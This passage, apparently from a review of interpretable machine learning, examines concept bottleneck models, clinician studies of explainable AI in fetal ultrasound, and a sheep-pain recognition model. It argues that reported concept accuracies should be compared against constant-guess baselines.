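A training method that guards against the worst possible correction reduced harm but lost more useful gain in all 21 comparisons with training for the average correction, which started from the same predictions. Lai and colleagues also tested the penalty that Verghese and colleagues had proposed to make partial corrections safer. On CUB, it reduced harm for all 80 concept sets but also raised the loss for all 80. Almost all of that increase was present before any correction, so part of the apparent improvement came from a worse starting point.

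*Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans* describes a modified concept bottleneck for fetal ultrasound that clinicians tested prospectively, on new cases as they arose. A review by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reports that 46 clinicians at six hospitals took part and found the explanations that outlined parts of the image useful in 72.4 percent of cases. These ratings suggest that clinicians would accept the system, but they don't measure whether it would improve their decisions.

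In a related experiment, ten clinicians estimated fetal age from ultrasound images with help from a model whose explanations used typical examples rather than named concepts. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* reports that the model's predictions reduced the clinicians' average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further improvement was not significant. Ten participants were enough to detect a gain of about eight days, but a study of that size could easily miss a real gain of one or two.

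Samples of this size are normal. The 51 studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review had a median of ten clinicians, and only two used concept bottlenecks. Six of the 51 explicitly tested whether explanations make clinicians less likely to accept wrong predictions, and only two of those six found that they did. Many researchers do not evaluate their explanations at all. Of the 387 studies counted in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound*, only 17 report any evaluation beyond presenting the explanations.

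None of these user studies tested a formally verified model or one with a causal graph. Bogani and colleagues mention CMR and C2BM as work on model structure, which they distinguish from their own question of whether people make better decisions when using the models. It is therefore unknown whether doctors make better decisions when they can read CMR's rulebook or block a path in a causal graph. Experiments with simulated experts show how such models respond to correct values, but not whether people would choose the right concepts to change or enter the right values.

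### What a bottleneck cost in recognising pain in sheep

Trained observers can judge a sheep's pain from its ears, eyes and nose. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026), in *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, built a bottleneck that predicts pain from eight such signs, for example "ear rotated" and "eye partly closed". Their dataset has 334 photos of sheep without pain, 126 with moderate pain and 24 with severe pain. Since always answering "no pain" would be right 69 percent of the time, they mainly report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

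κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Always answering "no pain" gives a kappa of 0, and perfect predictions give 1. The bottleneck reached 0.524, and an ordinary network with no explanations reached 0.609. A third model, which compares the photo with written descriptions of the signs, reached 0.578. Its explanations were fluent, but removing a whole description changed the score of the predicted answer by only about 0.0001, so the explanations had almost no connection to the prediction.

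The bottleneck's disadvantage of 0.054 to 0.085 is about as large as the variation between test runs, and Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán do not claim that the differences are significant. They also did not test whether farmers make better decisions with the model.

Training the bottleneck without labels for the signs hardly changed its kappa, which was 0.528, but reduced its concept accuracy from 80.1 to 10.9 percent. The answer still depended entirely on eight scores named after clinical signs, but the scores no longer matched those signs.

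### Concept accuracy compared with a constant guess

A concept accuracy of 80.1 percent sounds good until one compares it with guessing. Most ears, eyes and noses in the photos look normal, so always naming the most common sign for each body part would be right 86.9 percent of the time. The paper's counts allow the same comparison for each part:

| Part of the face | Constant guess | Bottleneck |
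|---|---|---|
| Ears | 87.0% | 90.9% |
| Eyes | 85.8% | 92.0% |
| Nose | 89.2% | 25.6% |
| All | 86.9% | 80.1% |

The table suggests that the model loses accuracy because of its errors on noses, not, as Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán say, because it gives up a little accuracy on common signs to detect the rare ones that indicate pain. The model beats the constant guess on ears and eyes, and the nose alone pulls its total below that guess. In a sample of twelve photos, the model labelled six of eleven noses severely tense, although all six were relaxed. It then counted this supposed tension as evidence against pain, so its explanation would badly mislead a farmer who read it.

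The paper recommends balanced recall, the share of real cases the model finds for each sign, averaged across signs so that rare ones count as much as common ones. The bottleneck model scores 56.3 percent and the constant guess 42.9 percent, so the model has learned something about the signs.

The bottleneck normally combines information from different parts of the face before scoring the signs. Without this step, concept accuracy rose to 91.1 percent, above the constant guess, but kappa fell to 0.446. That was 0.163 below the ordinary network, almost twice the original gap.

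Rare concepts can inflate concept accuracy, as they did with the CUB attributes, so every reported accuracy should be compared with the accuracy of always giving the more common answer. In Bogani and colleagues' email test, 67 of 1,000 emails asked the reader to open an attachment, so always answering "no" would be right 93.3 percent of the time. The model's detector found only 7 percent of these emails, yet the published figures imply that its accuracy was about 94 percent. For the six bird concepts in the same paper, always giving the more common answer would match 83 percent of the training labels.

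Furby and colleagues' skin model has a concept accuracy of 91.2 percent, which is hard to interpret because some of the concepts may be rare. They kept every concept that occurred at least 50 times in a dataset of roughly 3,900 images. For a concept that occurred only about 50 times, always answering "absent" would be right about 99 percent of the time.
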